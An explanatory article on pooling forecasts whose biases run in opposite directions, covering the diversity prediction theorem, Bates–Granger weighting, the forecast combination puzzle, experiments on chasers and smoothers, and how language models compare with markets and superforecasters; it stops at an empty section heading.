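# Combining Forecasters with Opposite Biases: When Pooling People and AI Models Cancels Errors

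## Forecasters who err in opposite directions

Pooling forecasts means combining several predictions of the same thing into one, most often by averaging them. Economists do it with growth projections and meteorologists with weather models. Averaging can help because random errors, some high and some low, tend to cancel out. Consistent biases may also offset each other when one forecaster habitually guesses high and another habitually guesses low, but this is much less dependable because it needs the right mixture of forecasters and the right kind of question.

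Suppose a shop sold 90 lamps in April and 100 in May, and two employees each forecast June sales. One is an extrapolator, who gives recent trends too much weight and expects them to continue. She forecasts 112. The other is a reversal-predictor, who expects recent changes to reverse. He thinks May was a lucky month and forecasts 92. The shop sells 100 lamps in June, so her forecast is 12 too high and his is 8 too low, but their average, 102, is off by only 2. The errors partly cancel because the true figure lies between the two forecasts, which researchers call bracketing.

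If both forecasts stay the same but June comes in at 120 lamps, she is 8 too low, he is 28 too low, and their average is 18 too low. The two employees still disagree by 20 lamps, but both forecasts are now too low, so their errors don't cancel. Anyone can see the disagreement when the forecasts are made, but they can't tell whether the errors are opposite until the outcome is known.

Real forecasters differ in roughly this way. In Clint Pennings's sales-forecasting experiments on students and professionals, about three-quarters were "chasers", who react strongly to the latest sales figures, and the rest were "smoothers", who stick closer to their own earlier forecasts (Rotterdam School of Management, 2016). Smoothers aren't quite reversal-predictors, because doubting that a trend will last is milder than expecting it to reverse. The split is starker among investors, and *Extrapolators and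 contrarians* (Andersen, Dimmock and colleagues, 2026) uses "contrarian" for those who expect reversal.

### Bias and noise

A single June is not enough to show that a forecaster is biased. Bias is error that goes in the same direction on average across many forecasts, and noise is error that varies unpredictably from one forecast to the next. The extrapolator's 12 might come from her usual habit, or she might have misread a spreadsheet. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, built a statistical model to separate the two, and they consider this difficult, arguably impossible, with only one event.

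Extrapolators complicate matters because their error changes sign, with forecasts that are too high after high values and too low after low ones. In *Overreaction in Expectations* (2021), Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues showed people 40 past values of a computer-generated series and had them forecast it for 40 more rounds. The experimenters controlled how much of each value carried over into the next, from nothing to all of it. When 60% carried over, participants forecast as though 85% did. When nothing carried over, and each value was a fresh random draw, they forecast as though 45% did. In the 60% series, whose long-run average was zero, the right forecast after a value of 20 was 12, but the participants' pattern implies about 17. After a value of −20, the right forecast was −12, and the pattern implies about −17.

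If a forecaster expects trends to continue, their errors may average close to zero over good months and bad, which would wrongly suggest that they are unbiased. Detecting the bias requires comparing each error with the direction of the last move. The same is true of a forecaster who expects reversals, whose errors change sign at the same times but in the opposite direction, so the two can keep offsetting each other in both rising and falling markets.

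The participants also forecast about as well as anyone could when changes carried over in full. Expecting a rise to last is therefore a bias only when the forecaster expects more of it to last than actually does. A person who expects part of a rise to fade will often be right.

Authors define "noise" differently. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, imagine ten sales analysts. If their average forecast is two points above the result, the analysts have an optimistic bias. If their forecasts differ from one another, that is noise, even if each analyst differs in the same way every time. By this definition, an office with equally strong extrapolators and reversal-predictors could have no bias. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses "noise" only for what varies afresh with each judgment and calls everything that stays with a person bias. That definition fits better here, because an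 extrapolator will still lean the same way next month and a manager can plan around it.

Averaging does not remove a bias that all the forecasters in a pool share, such as a tendency to extrapolate. Arbuzov considers twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their judgments cuts noise to 0.29 times that of one judge, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would.

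But a pool can do well even when its members' biases don't cancel. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

Some pools use a fixed rule such as the plain average, and others learn their weights from track records. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a scheme, proposed by Bates and Granger in 1969, that corrects each set of forecasts for any bias it has shown and then gives more weight to the forecaster with the smaller recent squared errors. In June, when the result was 100, the extrapolator's squared error was 144 and the reversal-predictor's was 64. If June is the whole record and the bias correction is skipped, the extrapolator gets a weight of 64/208, or about 31%, for July, and the reversal-predictor gets the other 69%.

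The correction comes first in that scheme because a manager who knows that the extrapolator forecasts 10 too high after every rise can subtract 10 and doesn't need a forecaster who predicts reversals. Combining forecasters with opposite biases is for the common situation in which nobody knows how large the biases are.

### Quantities and probabilities

Researchers judge a forecast of a quantity, such as lamp sales, by the size of the error or by its square. Much of the recent evidence on people and AI instead concerns yes-or-no events, for which the forecaster states a probability. The usual measure for these forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

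The day before Iowa's Senate election in November 2026, forecasters at the company Good Judgment gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning, and traders on the betting site Polymarket gave him 43%, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Turek won. The 52% forecast scores (1 − 0.52)², or 0.230, and the 43% forecast scores 0.325. Their average, 47.5%, scores 0.276.

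Both forecasts were too low. The outcome of a yes-or-no question is 1 or 0, so any two probabilities between those values are either both too low or both too high, and they cannot bracket the outcome as in the lamp-sales example. Opposite biases show up only when someone compares the stated probabilities with how often the events happened over many questions.

In a toy example from Satopää and colleagues, somebody flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 0.25. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 0.36, and one who believes 40% answers 0.16. Their average is 0.26. Over many rounds, the first forecaster would score about 0.200, the second about 0.196, and the average 0.188, almost the same as the correct answer would score. The biases nearly cancel, even though in every round both forecasts are too low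 if two heads come up and too high if they don't.

In the same example, a forecaster who has seen the first toss answers 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads. These answers vary with the outcome, so the variation is information rather than noise, and the forecaster scores 0.125. A second forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one also answers 0 or 0.5, in the same proportions, but scores 0.25, no better than someone who always says 50%. The two sets of answers look alike until the outcomes are known. Averaging the two forecasts gives a score of 0.156, which is worse than the informed forecaster's score alone.

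A forecaster is calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring useful information, for example by answering 0.25 in every round of the coin game regardless of what the first toss might reveal. Large crowds are fairly well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reported on a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, which found that forecasts generally matched event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

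### Where forecasts come from

Statistical models fit a formula to past numbers and project it forward. They are inexpensive and hard to beat on regular series, but they cannot use a news story unless someone first turns it into numbers, as Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*.

In a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 43 cents, observers read the price as a 43% probability. The price is itself a kind of pooled forecast that gives more weight to people who stake more money.

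Forecasting tournaments score many people's answers to the same questions. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran four between 2011 and 2015, with over 20,000 forecasters making more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions, according to *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, 2023). The platform Metaculus still runs tournaments and pools entrants' answers into a "Community Prediction". For its autumn 2026 cup, Metaculus (2026) promised a larger prize fund if the Community Prediction beat a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras.

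Superforecasters are people with a record of top accuracy in such tournaments. Good Judgment publishes their probabilities, including the 52% for Turek. Across the 16 Senate races the company scored, they beat Polymarket's prices by 0.086 to 0.101, and they stayed ahead under either outcome of the undecided Alaska race. Sixteen races is a small sample, and the company was scoring its own forecasters.

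A language model is an AI system trained on text, and it can state a probability for a question asked in words. By July 2026, the best systems built on language models were statistically tied with superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasts about future events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

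### Independent forecasts and borrowed ones

The two employees in the lamp shop wrote down their forecasts separately. Suppose the reversal-predictor had seen his colleague's 112 first, lost confidence and written 101 instead of 92. The actual June figure was 100, so his own error would have shrunk from 8 to 1. But the average of the two forecasts would have risen from 102 to 106.5, increasing its error from 2 to 6.5.

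In much of what businesses call combined forecasting, people start from the model's forecast instead of making their own. In survey results cited in the review *Forecasting* (2020), 55.6% of forecasts mixed statistical and judgmental methods, and the most frequent form of judgmental forecasting in practice is a person adjusting a model's output.

Language models also borrow from other forecasts. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger looked at questions for which they had given the models the current market forecast. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts, and on 26 of 122 questions it returned the market's number exactly. GPT-4.5 scored well, but averaging its answers with the market forecasts would have given almost the same result as using the market forecasts alone.

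Seeing other people's work is not harmful in general. Satopää and colleagues recount that teams trained against groupthink helped raise accuracy in the intelligence tournaments. People who talk can share information as well as errors, but talking also reduces the independence that makes it useful to average their forecasts later.

### What a pool has to beat

People who claim that pooling "works" often don't say what they are comparing the pool with. They may mean that it beats its average member, its best member, or a simple baseline that needs no forecaster. In the lamp shop, the baseline forecast is that June will match May, at 100.

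| June sales | Extrapolator (112) | Reversal-predictor (92) | Their average miss | Pool (102) | Same as May (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 high | 8 low | 10 | 2 high | exact |
| 110 | 2 high | 18 low | 10 | 8 low | 10 low |
| 120 | 8 low | 28 low | 18 | 18 low | 20 low |

If sales are 100, the pooled forecast is more accurate than either employee's, but copying May's figure would have been more accurate still. If sales are 110, they still fall between the two forecasts, but the extrapolator's is much more accurate than the pooled one. If sales are 120, the pooled forecast's error is no smaller than the employees' average error.

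The squared error of a plain average of forecasts is never larger than the average squared error of its members, a result called the diversity prediction theorem. Beating the average member is therefore an easy standard, but it is still a fair comparison for someone who would otherwise have picked an employee at random.

Beating the best member is harder. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) calls the weighted average the most popular way to combine forecasts but acknowledges that it does not always beat the best member. The best member is also known only in hindsight. In May, a manager could only have backed the employee with the better record, and a pool may well beat that employee even if it loses to the one who turned out closer.

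For someone making a decision, the standard that matters is often the forecast already available, and language models have so far done poorly against it. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, most of them AI systems, by 11 August 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared those with enough resolved market questions against the market price they had been given. Of these, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported a month earlier that one AI system ranked above the superforecasters on the same market questions. Both results can be true because they use different benchmarks.

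A forecaster who is less accurate than a market's price might still improve it when the two are averaged, if the forecaster's errors differ enough from the market's. Vaticinus Research (2026) tried to measure this directly over 25 rounds of ForecastBench in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. Leading models added almost no information to a liquid market's price throughout. Superforecasters added far more, but the company had only one round of human forecasts.

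## The mathematics of averaging forecasts

Whether a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one depends on how their errors combine. If errors count by their squares, a plain average obeys an exact rule, the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd error = average error − prediction diversity

Crowd error is the squared error of the pooled forecast, and average error is the mean of the members' squared errors. Prediction diversity is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean, so it measures how much the members disagree.

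### Proof and origins

Write s for one member's forecast, c for the pooled forecast and t for the true figure. The member's error has two parts, the distance from the forecast to the pool and the distance from the pool to the truth:

s − t = (s − c) + (c − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(s − t)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − t) + (c − t)²

Averaging each term over all the members turns the left side into the average error and (s − c)² into prediction diversity. The last term is the crowd error, which is the same for every member. The middle term averages to zero because c is the mean of the forecasts, so the distances above it offset the distances below it. This leaves average error = prediction diversity + crowd error, which is the theorem rearranged.

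The table applies this to the lamp shop. In the second row, another extrapolator, who forecasts 106, takes the reversal-predictor's place.

| Forecasts | June sales | Average error | Diversity | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 and 92 | 100 | 104 | 100 | 4 |
| 112 and 106 | 100 | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 112 and 92 | 110 | 164 | 100 | 64 |
| 112 and 92 | 120 | 424 | 100 | 324 |

The two extrapolators have a lower average error than the mixed pair, 90 against 104, but pooling their forecasts gives an error about 20 times as large. The last two rows keep the original forecasts and change the outcome. Diversity stays at 100 because it depends only on the forecasts, while the crowd error rises to 324. A manager can calculate diversity in May but can't calculate the average error until the sales figures arrive.

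Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, calls the diversity prediction theorem trivial and proves it with the Pythagorean theorem. The first pair of forecasts can be plotted as the point (112, 92), with the truth at (100, 100) and the pool at (102, 102). The line from the truth to the pool meets the line from the pool to the forecasts at a right angle, so their squared lengths, 8 and 200, add up to 208, the squared distance from the truth to the forecasts. Dividing each by the number of forecasters gives the pool's squared error (4), the variance of the forecasts (100) and the forecasters' average squared error (104).

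Krogh and Vedelsby derived the identity for groups of neural networks in 1994, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and called the disagreement term "ambiguity". Their version also covers unequal weights, as long as the weights are positive and add up to one. In *Leveraging Diversity*, the social scientist Scott Page calls the identity the "diversity prediction theorem". He illustrates it with a contest that the scientist Francis Galton analysed in 1907, in which visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth guessed the weight of an ox. The average squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4, leaving a squared crowd error of 0.6. A typical guess was therefore about 54 pounds out, while the average guess was less than one pound out.

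### Beating the better forecaster

Diversity is an average of squares and can't be negative, so a pool always matches or beats its average member. If two forecasts bracket the truth, with a larger miss L and a smaller miss S, their average misses by (L − S)/2. It therefore beats the better forecast only if L is less than three times S. The lamp shop's average does so when June sales are 100 and the misses are 12 and 8, but not when sales are 110 and the misses are 18 and 2.

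If two forecasts fall on the same side of the truth, with a larger error L and a smaller error S, their average misses by (L + S)/2. This is never smaller than S, so the average cannot beat the better forecast.

Bracketing matters more when errors are measured by their absolute size, because the pool then beats its average member only if the forecasts bracket the truth. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, which introduced the term "bracketing", reports experiments in which people often missed even this advantage and expected that averaging two estimates would gain them nothing over relying on a typical judge. Two forecasters bracket the truth half the time if their errors are independent and each is as likely to be high as low. An extrapolator and a reversal-predictor could bracket it much more often, though the three-to-one limit still applies whenever they do.

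### Does more disagreement make a pool more accurate?

The theorem holds for any list of numbers, so it is not evidence that a group forecasts well or that its members disagree for useful reasons. If the two employees submitted their house numbers as forecasts, the pool's squared error would still equal their average squared error minus their diversity. A manager therefore can't conclude, just because the theorem subtracts diversity, that hiring people who disagree more will improve the pool.

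It also depends on squaring the errors. Suppose instead that the penalty for a miss is the square root of its size in lamps, so it rises steeply for the first few lamps and then more slowly. When sales are 100, forecasts of 112 and 106 have penalties of 3.46 and 2.45, which average 2.96. Their pool, 109, has a penalty of 3.00, slightly worse than that average. Pooling still helps a lot with forecasts of 112 and 92, which bracket the truth. Their average penalty is 3.15, and the pool's is 1.41.

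Romaniega objects that average error and diversity both come from the same forecasts, so nobody can raise one and assume that the other stays the same. If the reversal-predictor had forecast 60 instead of 92, diversity would have risen from 100 to 676, but the average error would have risen from 104 to 872 and the crowd error from 4 to 196. In Romaniega's own example, diversity more than triples and the crowd error becomes over forty times larger.

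Some of this criticism is aimed at a lecture in which Page explained badly mistaken crowds as like-minded people who are all wrong. Romaniega points out that a crowd's error is large whenever its average error far exceeds its diversity, even if its members disagree widely. Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*. Romaniega quotes a passage from it in which Page writes that choosing the three most diverse forecasters makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

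The theorem does support a narrower claim, stated in *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), that if two pools have the same average error, the more diverse one is more accurate. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) showed experimentally when this condition holds. When they added more decision trees of the same kind to a pool, the trees' average bias and variance stayed constant, and all of the improvement came from diversity. But when they compared pools of small and larger neural networks on images of handwritten digits, the small networks disagreed more, yet their pools were less accurate because each network was so much less accurate. They conclude that nobody should maximize diversity for its own sake.

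Disagreement can also be a warning that some forecasts are bad. Since the crowd error can't be negative, diversity can't exceed the average error, so a pool whose members are far apart must contain some bad forecasts. Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose training examples for five networks. They started with one example and repeatedly added the one, out of 800 random examples, on which the networks disagreed most. These networks learned better than others that received examples at random.

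#### The guessing experiments

*Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (Nobre and Fontanari, 2020) tested the link between prediction diversity and accuracy on science and engineering students in São Paulo. When 105 of them guessed the number of candies in a jar that held 636, the average guess was 531. Another 139 students guessed the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. Their average guesses were 22.0 cm for the strip, which was 22.4 cm long, and 561 pages for the book, which had 784.

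For each task, the experimenters then drew thousands of random subgroups and checked whether the more diverse ones had more accurate averages. For the candies, the correlation between diversity and error lay between −0.005 and 0.07, depending on subgroup size. For the paper strip, it ranged from 0.28 in groups of 10 to −0.11 in groups of 60. If diversity reliably helped, the correlations would have been strongly negative.

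This result does not contradict the theorem, which is a mathematical identity. Within each subgroup, crowd error equalled average error minus diversity exactly. The abstract describes the result as disagreement with the theorem, but the paper itself says that the popular inference from the theorem is what fails. The theorem does not specify how average error changes from one subgroup to the next. When a subgroup happened to include wilder guesses, its diversity and its members' average error rose by about the same amount, so the crowd error stayed roughly the same.

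However, the experiments can't show what happens when someone deliberately adds a person who reasons differently, because subgroups from a single class differ in diversity only by chance. They do show that enlarging a group with a shared bias can make its average less likely to be close to the right answer. Random groups of five had the best chance of landing within 5% of the right number of candies, at 14%. Even a single random guess was more likely to be that close than the average of 20 or more, because the averages of larger groups clustered more tightly around the class's overall average, which was too low.

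Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, repeated the test on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict quarterly figures such as US economic output. In this survey, crowd errors tended to be larger when the forecasts were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.31 for forecasts of the current quarter and 0.14 for forecasts a year ahead. This is probably because economists both disagree more and make larger errors when a quarter is hard to predict.

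Across 8,650 sets of economists' forecasts, the average beat every economist in 1.7% of cases and most of them in 66.8%. Reia and Fontanari simulated forecasters with the same spread, whose guesses scattered independently around the true figure. The average of those guesses beat most of the simulated forecasters in 99.8% of cases. Reia and Fontanari attribute the gap between 66.8% and 99.8% to bias, but some of it may come from events that surprised all the economists, such as a recession nobody foresaw. The simulated guesses were centred on the actual outcome, which real economists could not have known.

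### Probabilities and votes

The Brier score is a squared error, so the theorem applies to it. In the Iowa Senate race, the forecasts of 52% and 43% had an average score of 0.2777 and a diversity of 0.0020, so the pool scored 0.2756. Most of the evidence on probabilities is similar. When two forecasts are only nine points apart, averaging them can't improve much on their average score for that question.

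Other measures of error need other ways of pooling. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so confident mistakes receive very large penalties. Wood and colleagues show that the theorem also holds for this score if the pool uses a normalized geometric mean. For a yes-or-no question, this means multiplying the odds of n forecasters and taking the nth root. Forecasts of 90% and 50% are odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean of these odds is 3 to 1, or 75%.

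If the event happens, the two forecasters score 0.105 and 0.693, or 0.399 on average, and the 75% pool scores 0.288. If it doesn't happen, they average 1.498 and the pool scores 1.386. The pool's score is 0.112 lower either way, so the gain is known before the outcome, as with squared errors. A plain average of 70% also beats the forecasters' average score, but by 0.043 if the event happens and 0.294 if it doesn't.

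In this example, the geometric pool is further from 50%, and extremizing also moves an averaged probability away from 50%. That does not make the geometric pool more accurate, and Wood and colleagues do not claim that it does. If the event does not happen, 70% scores better than 75%.

The theorem does not hold for votes that are simply right or wrong. Suppose two people vote yes, one votes no, and the majority decides. If the correct answer is yes, the group is right although a third of its members are wrong. If the correct answer is no, the group is wrong although only two-thirds of its members are. The same disagreement therefore makes the group's error lower than its members' average error in the first case and higher in the second. Wood and colleagues prove that no voting rule avoids this problem.

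### Bias, variance and covariance

The theorem describes one outcome at a time. Planning a pool requires the error to expect over many outcomes, and for n forecasters with equal weights that is

expected crowd error = (average bias)² + (average variance)/n + (1 − 1/n) × (average covariance)

Variance is the average squared size of a forecaster's noise. Covariance is the average product of two forecasters' noise. It is positive if they tend to err in the same direction and negative if they tend to err in opposite directions.

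Suppose that after a good month the extrapolator is 10 too high on average and the reversal-predictor 8 too low, and that each has independent noise with a variance of 36. The average bias is 1, so the expected crowd error is 1 + 18 = 19. If the second forecaster were 8 too high instead, the average bias would be 9 and the expected crowd error 81 + 18 = 99. The individual forecasters' expected errors average 118 in both cases. Adding more forecasters like the second pair would shrink the 18 towards zero but would not reduce the 81.

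Those biases apply after good months. If they change sign after bad months, each forecaster's bias averages zero, and the habits appear in the variance and covariance terms instead. Ignoring the extra noise, the variances are 100 and 64, the covariance is −80, and the expected crowd error is 41 − 40 = 1, the same as before. So for people who lean on trends, opposite biases usually appear in the data as negative covariance.

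Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) build on this formula in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* They call a crowd wise if its weighted average has no more expected squared error than one member picked at random, with odds that may favour people with better records. They conclude that the most useful person to add is the one whose judgments differ most from the others', and that a crowd does best when its members' judgments correlate as negatively as possible. It can therefore be better to add a less skilled forecaster than a more skilled one who thinks like everybody else.

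They use "best", however, to mean the largest advantage over the crowd's own members, which is not the same as the greatest accuracy. When they reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had steered people towards biased bets on sports, the crowd was not particularly accurate, but it still beat the individuals. Their result therefore favours averaging over picking one member, but it does not guarantee that the average will be accurate.

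### Weights for two forecasters

A pool with unequal weights can do better still, if somebody knows the right weights. Give the extrapolator a weight of w and the reversal-predictor 1 − w. Assume that neither has an overall bias, and write σ₁ and σ₂ for the typical sizes (standard deviations) of their errors and ρ for the correlation between those errors. The expected squared error of the pool is

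w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

As w varies, this traces a U-shaped curve whose lowest point is at

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

These are the Bates–Granger weights. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) credits Bates, Granger and Reid with first developing a general model for combining forecasts optimally. If the correlation ρ is zero, the weights reduce to the rule that gave the extrapolator 31% of the weight in the lamp shop, where the misses were 12 and 8. The table keeps those misses and changes the correlation. The reversal-predictor alone has an expected squared error of 64.

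| Correlation of errors | Ideal weight on extrapolator | Error with ideal weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40% | 0 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 37% | 22.7 | 28 |
| 0 | 31% | 44.3 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 61.7 | 76 |
| 0.8 | −24% | 61.0 | 90.4 |

Equal weights beat the reversal-predictor alone only if the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is below 0.25. Above 0.67, which is the smaller error size divided by the larger, the ideal weight on the extrapolator is negative. The errors are then so similar, and the extrapolator's so much larger, that the best forecast lies beyond the reversal-predictor's, on the side away from the extrapolator's. Between 0.25 and 0.67, the extrapolator should get some weight because its disagreements help correct the reversal-predictor. Researchers who compare language models with market prices also test whether the weaker forecaster should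 get some weight.

### Weights for trends

The Bates–Granger formula takes as given the size of each forecaster's errors and the correlation between those errors. For trend forecasters, both follow from how much of a trend lasts.

Call the last change in sales d, and suppose that the next change will be φ times d plus an unpredictable part. If φ is 1, the whole change repeats. If φ is 0, the last change holds no information about the next, and if φ is negative, part of the change reverses. The extrapolator forecasts a change of +a times d, and the reversal-predictor forecasts −c times d. A pool with weight w on the extrapolator therefore forecasts

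[wa − (1 − w)c] × d

The pool has no bias if the part in square brackets equals φ, which requires

w = (φ + c) / (a + c)

With a = 0.6 and c = 0.4, the ideal weight on the extrapolator is φ + 0.4. For these values, the table gives the absolute size of each forecast's systematic error as a multiple of d.

| φ | Ideal weight on extrapolator | Equal-weight pool | Extrapolator | Reversal-predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
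| −0.3 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 120% | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Equal weights remove the bias completely at φ = 0.1, where the two forecasters' biases are equal and opposite. At φ = 0.5 the forecasters still err in opposite directions, but the equal-weight average has four times the bias of the extrapolator alone. Equal weights beat both forecasters only while φ lies between −0.15 and 0.35. At either end of that range one bias is exactly three times the other, consistent with the bracketing rule. If φ is above 0.6 or below −0.4, both forecasters err in the same direction and no mixture with positive weights can remove the bias. The original lamp-shop forecasts, 112 and 92 after a rise of 10, correspond to a = 1.2 and c = 0.8, so averaging them equally removes the bias if a fifth of each change carries over.

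Two forecasters with opposite biases can still have positively correlated errors, because the unpredictable part of the change affects both of them equally. Suppose φ is 0.1, and past changes and the unpredictable part each have a typical size of 10 lamps. Each forecaster's expected squared error is then 125, with 25 from the bias and 100 from the unpredictable part. The biases contribute −25 to the covariance of the errors and the unpredictable part contributes +100, so the errors have a correlation of 75/125 = +0.6. Averaging the two forecasts still removes the bias completely, leaving an expected squared error of 100.

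### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Someone who knew φ, or the error sizes and their correlation, could always do at least as well as a plain average. People who estimate the weights from past data often do worse than the plain average. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, and *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes estimation error as its most studied explanation. A plain average requires no estimates of how precise the forecasters are or how their errors are related. It treats them as interchangeable, as Clemen and Winkler (1986) observe.

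Using the wrong weight adds error equal to the square of the mistake in the weight, times the variance of the gap between the two forecasters' errors. With equal weights, the mistake is fixed at the distance between 50% and the ideal weight, while with estimated weights it varies with the sample. Estimated weights do better only if their typical mistake is smaller than that fixed distance. If the ideal weight is 31%, equal weights are off by 19 points, so an estimate that is typically off by more than that does worse than equal weights.

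This comparison assumes that the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the forecasts. The two are usually related because both come from the same data. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the pool can then be biased even when every forecaster in it is unbiased. They also discuss Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore correlations between forecasters' errors and weight forecasters by their track records alone. This gives up the theoretically ideal weights but leaves less to estimate.

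Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, consider how much estimated weights can improve on equal weights. Their approximation for the error that estimation adds implies that, if two forecasters have independent errors of typical sizes 12 and 8, estimated weights would match equal weights after about six months of records. With sizes 10 and 9, this would take about 90 months. In the second case, the ideal weight on the less accurate forecaster is 45%, and knowing it exactly would cut the expected squared error only from 45.3 to 44.8.

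The ideal weights may also change faster than a manager can learn them. Suppose φ is 0.5 for a few years and then drops to −0.3. A manager who learned the ideal weights in the first period gives the extrapolator 90% of the weight. If the manager keeps those weights after the drop, the pool's bias is 0.8 times the last change. Equal weights would miss by 0.4 times the last change in both periods, so after the drop their squared bias would be a quarter of the manager's.

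Researchers keep looking for ways around the problem. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes adjusting the combined forecast for its own recent errors, which takes one estimated correction instead of one per member. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on simulated series whose right weight is known, so that it can infer the weight for a new series. But *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights on the same forecasts must differ surprisingly widely before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully in accuracy, so even a real improvement may be hard to detect.

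Elliott and Liao tested the weights on forecasts of real US economic output from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They formed 6,648 groups of three economists who had all forecast at least 40 of the same quarters. In about half of the groups, the plain average beat the estimated weights on quarters not used to estimate them. Even after they used a simple statistical model to remove the surprises that hit everyone, the errors of every pair of economists were positively correlated, and most economists were about equally accurate.

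One study of economists' forecasts concludes that ideal weights bring large gains only if some forecasters are much better than others or if the forecasters' errors are negatively correlated once shared surprises are removed. A forecaster who strongly extrapolates trends and one who strongly predicts reversals would meet the second condition, but no pair of economists in the survey did.

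## Sales forecasts by trend chasers, smoothers and statistical models

Economists who forecast US output tend to make similar errors, which limits how much averaging their forecasts can help. Opposite biases are more likely among sales forecasters. Pennings (2016), in *Advancements in Demand Forecasting*, describes the experiments that distinguish chasers, who overreact to new figures, from smoothers, who underreact.

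### How chasers and smoothers react to new figures

Pennings and his co-authors, Jan van Dalen and Laurens Rook, ran their experiment on 357 business students and 72 professional planners from manufacturing companies. Everyone studied 18 periods of past sales for the same artificial product and then forecast the next 18 periods one at a time, seeing the actual figure after each forecast. The product's underlying sales level drifted at random, and a separate random disturbance of the same typical size affected each period, so only part of each unexpected change in sales carried over into later periods.

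The best forecast for a series like this is a weighted average of the latest sales figure and the previous forecast. The ideal weight on the latest figure is

(√(q(q + 4)) − q) / 2

where q is the variance of the drift divided by the variance of the disturbance. In the experiment q was 1, so the ideal weight was 61.8%.

To test whether people fell into distinct types, Pennings reduced each person's 18 forecasts to eight numbers with a wavelet transform, which records both the size and the timing of the swings in a series. A clustering algorithm then grouped people with similar numbers. The students split into 271 chasers (76%) and 86 smoothers, and the professionals into 59 chasers and 13 smoothers. The students' assigned roles and incentives had no detectable effect on which group they belonged to.

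Splitting the students into two groups accounted for 78% of the variation in those numbers, but halving a set of values spread evenly along one scale would account for 75%. Pennings tried between two and eight groups, so the procedure could not have returned a single one. Chasers and smoothers may therefore be people towards either end of a continuum rather than two separate types.

Still, chasers on average put a weight of 78% on the latest sales figure, while smoothers put 36.5% on it. If a chaser and a smoother had both forecast 90 lamps for May and the shop sold 100, the ideal forecast for June would be 96.2. The chaser would forecast 97.8 and the smoother 93.7. Chasers also saw short-term trends in random movement, while smoothers' forecasts kept drifting back towards a fixed figure of about 597 units. Neither group showed signs of learning over the 18 rounds.

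The split may also explain why Pennings's result disagrees with earlier work. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, concluded that people overreact when demand is stable and underreact when it is unstable. Pennings's series was fairly unstable, yet a single estimate for all the students gave a weight of 70%, which is an overreaction. He argues that such estimates mislead because they blend two habits, and 70% matches neither group's weight.

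The smoother looks like a reversal-predictor here because his June forecast of 93.7 is below May's sales of 100, but it is low only because he stays close to his old forecast. Had he forecast 110 for May, the same rise in sales from 90 to 100 would have led him to forecast 106 for June, while a reversal-predictor would still have forecast less than 100. Smoothers come closest to predicting reversals when they drift back towards their fixed figure, because they then expect unusually high or low sales to return to normal.

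### Who is in the pool

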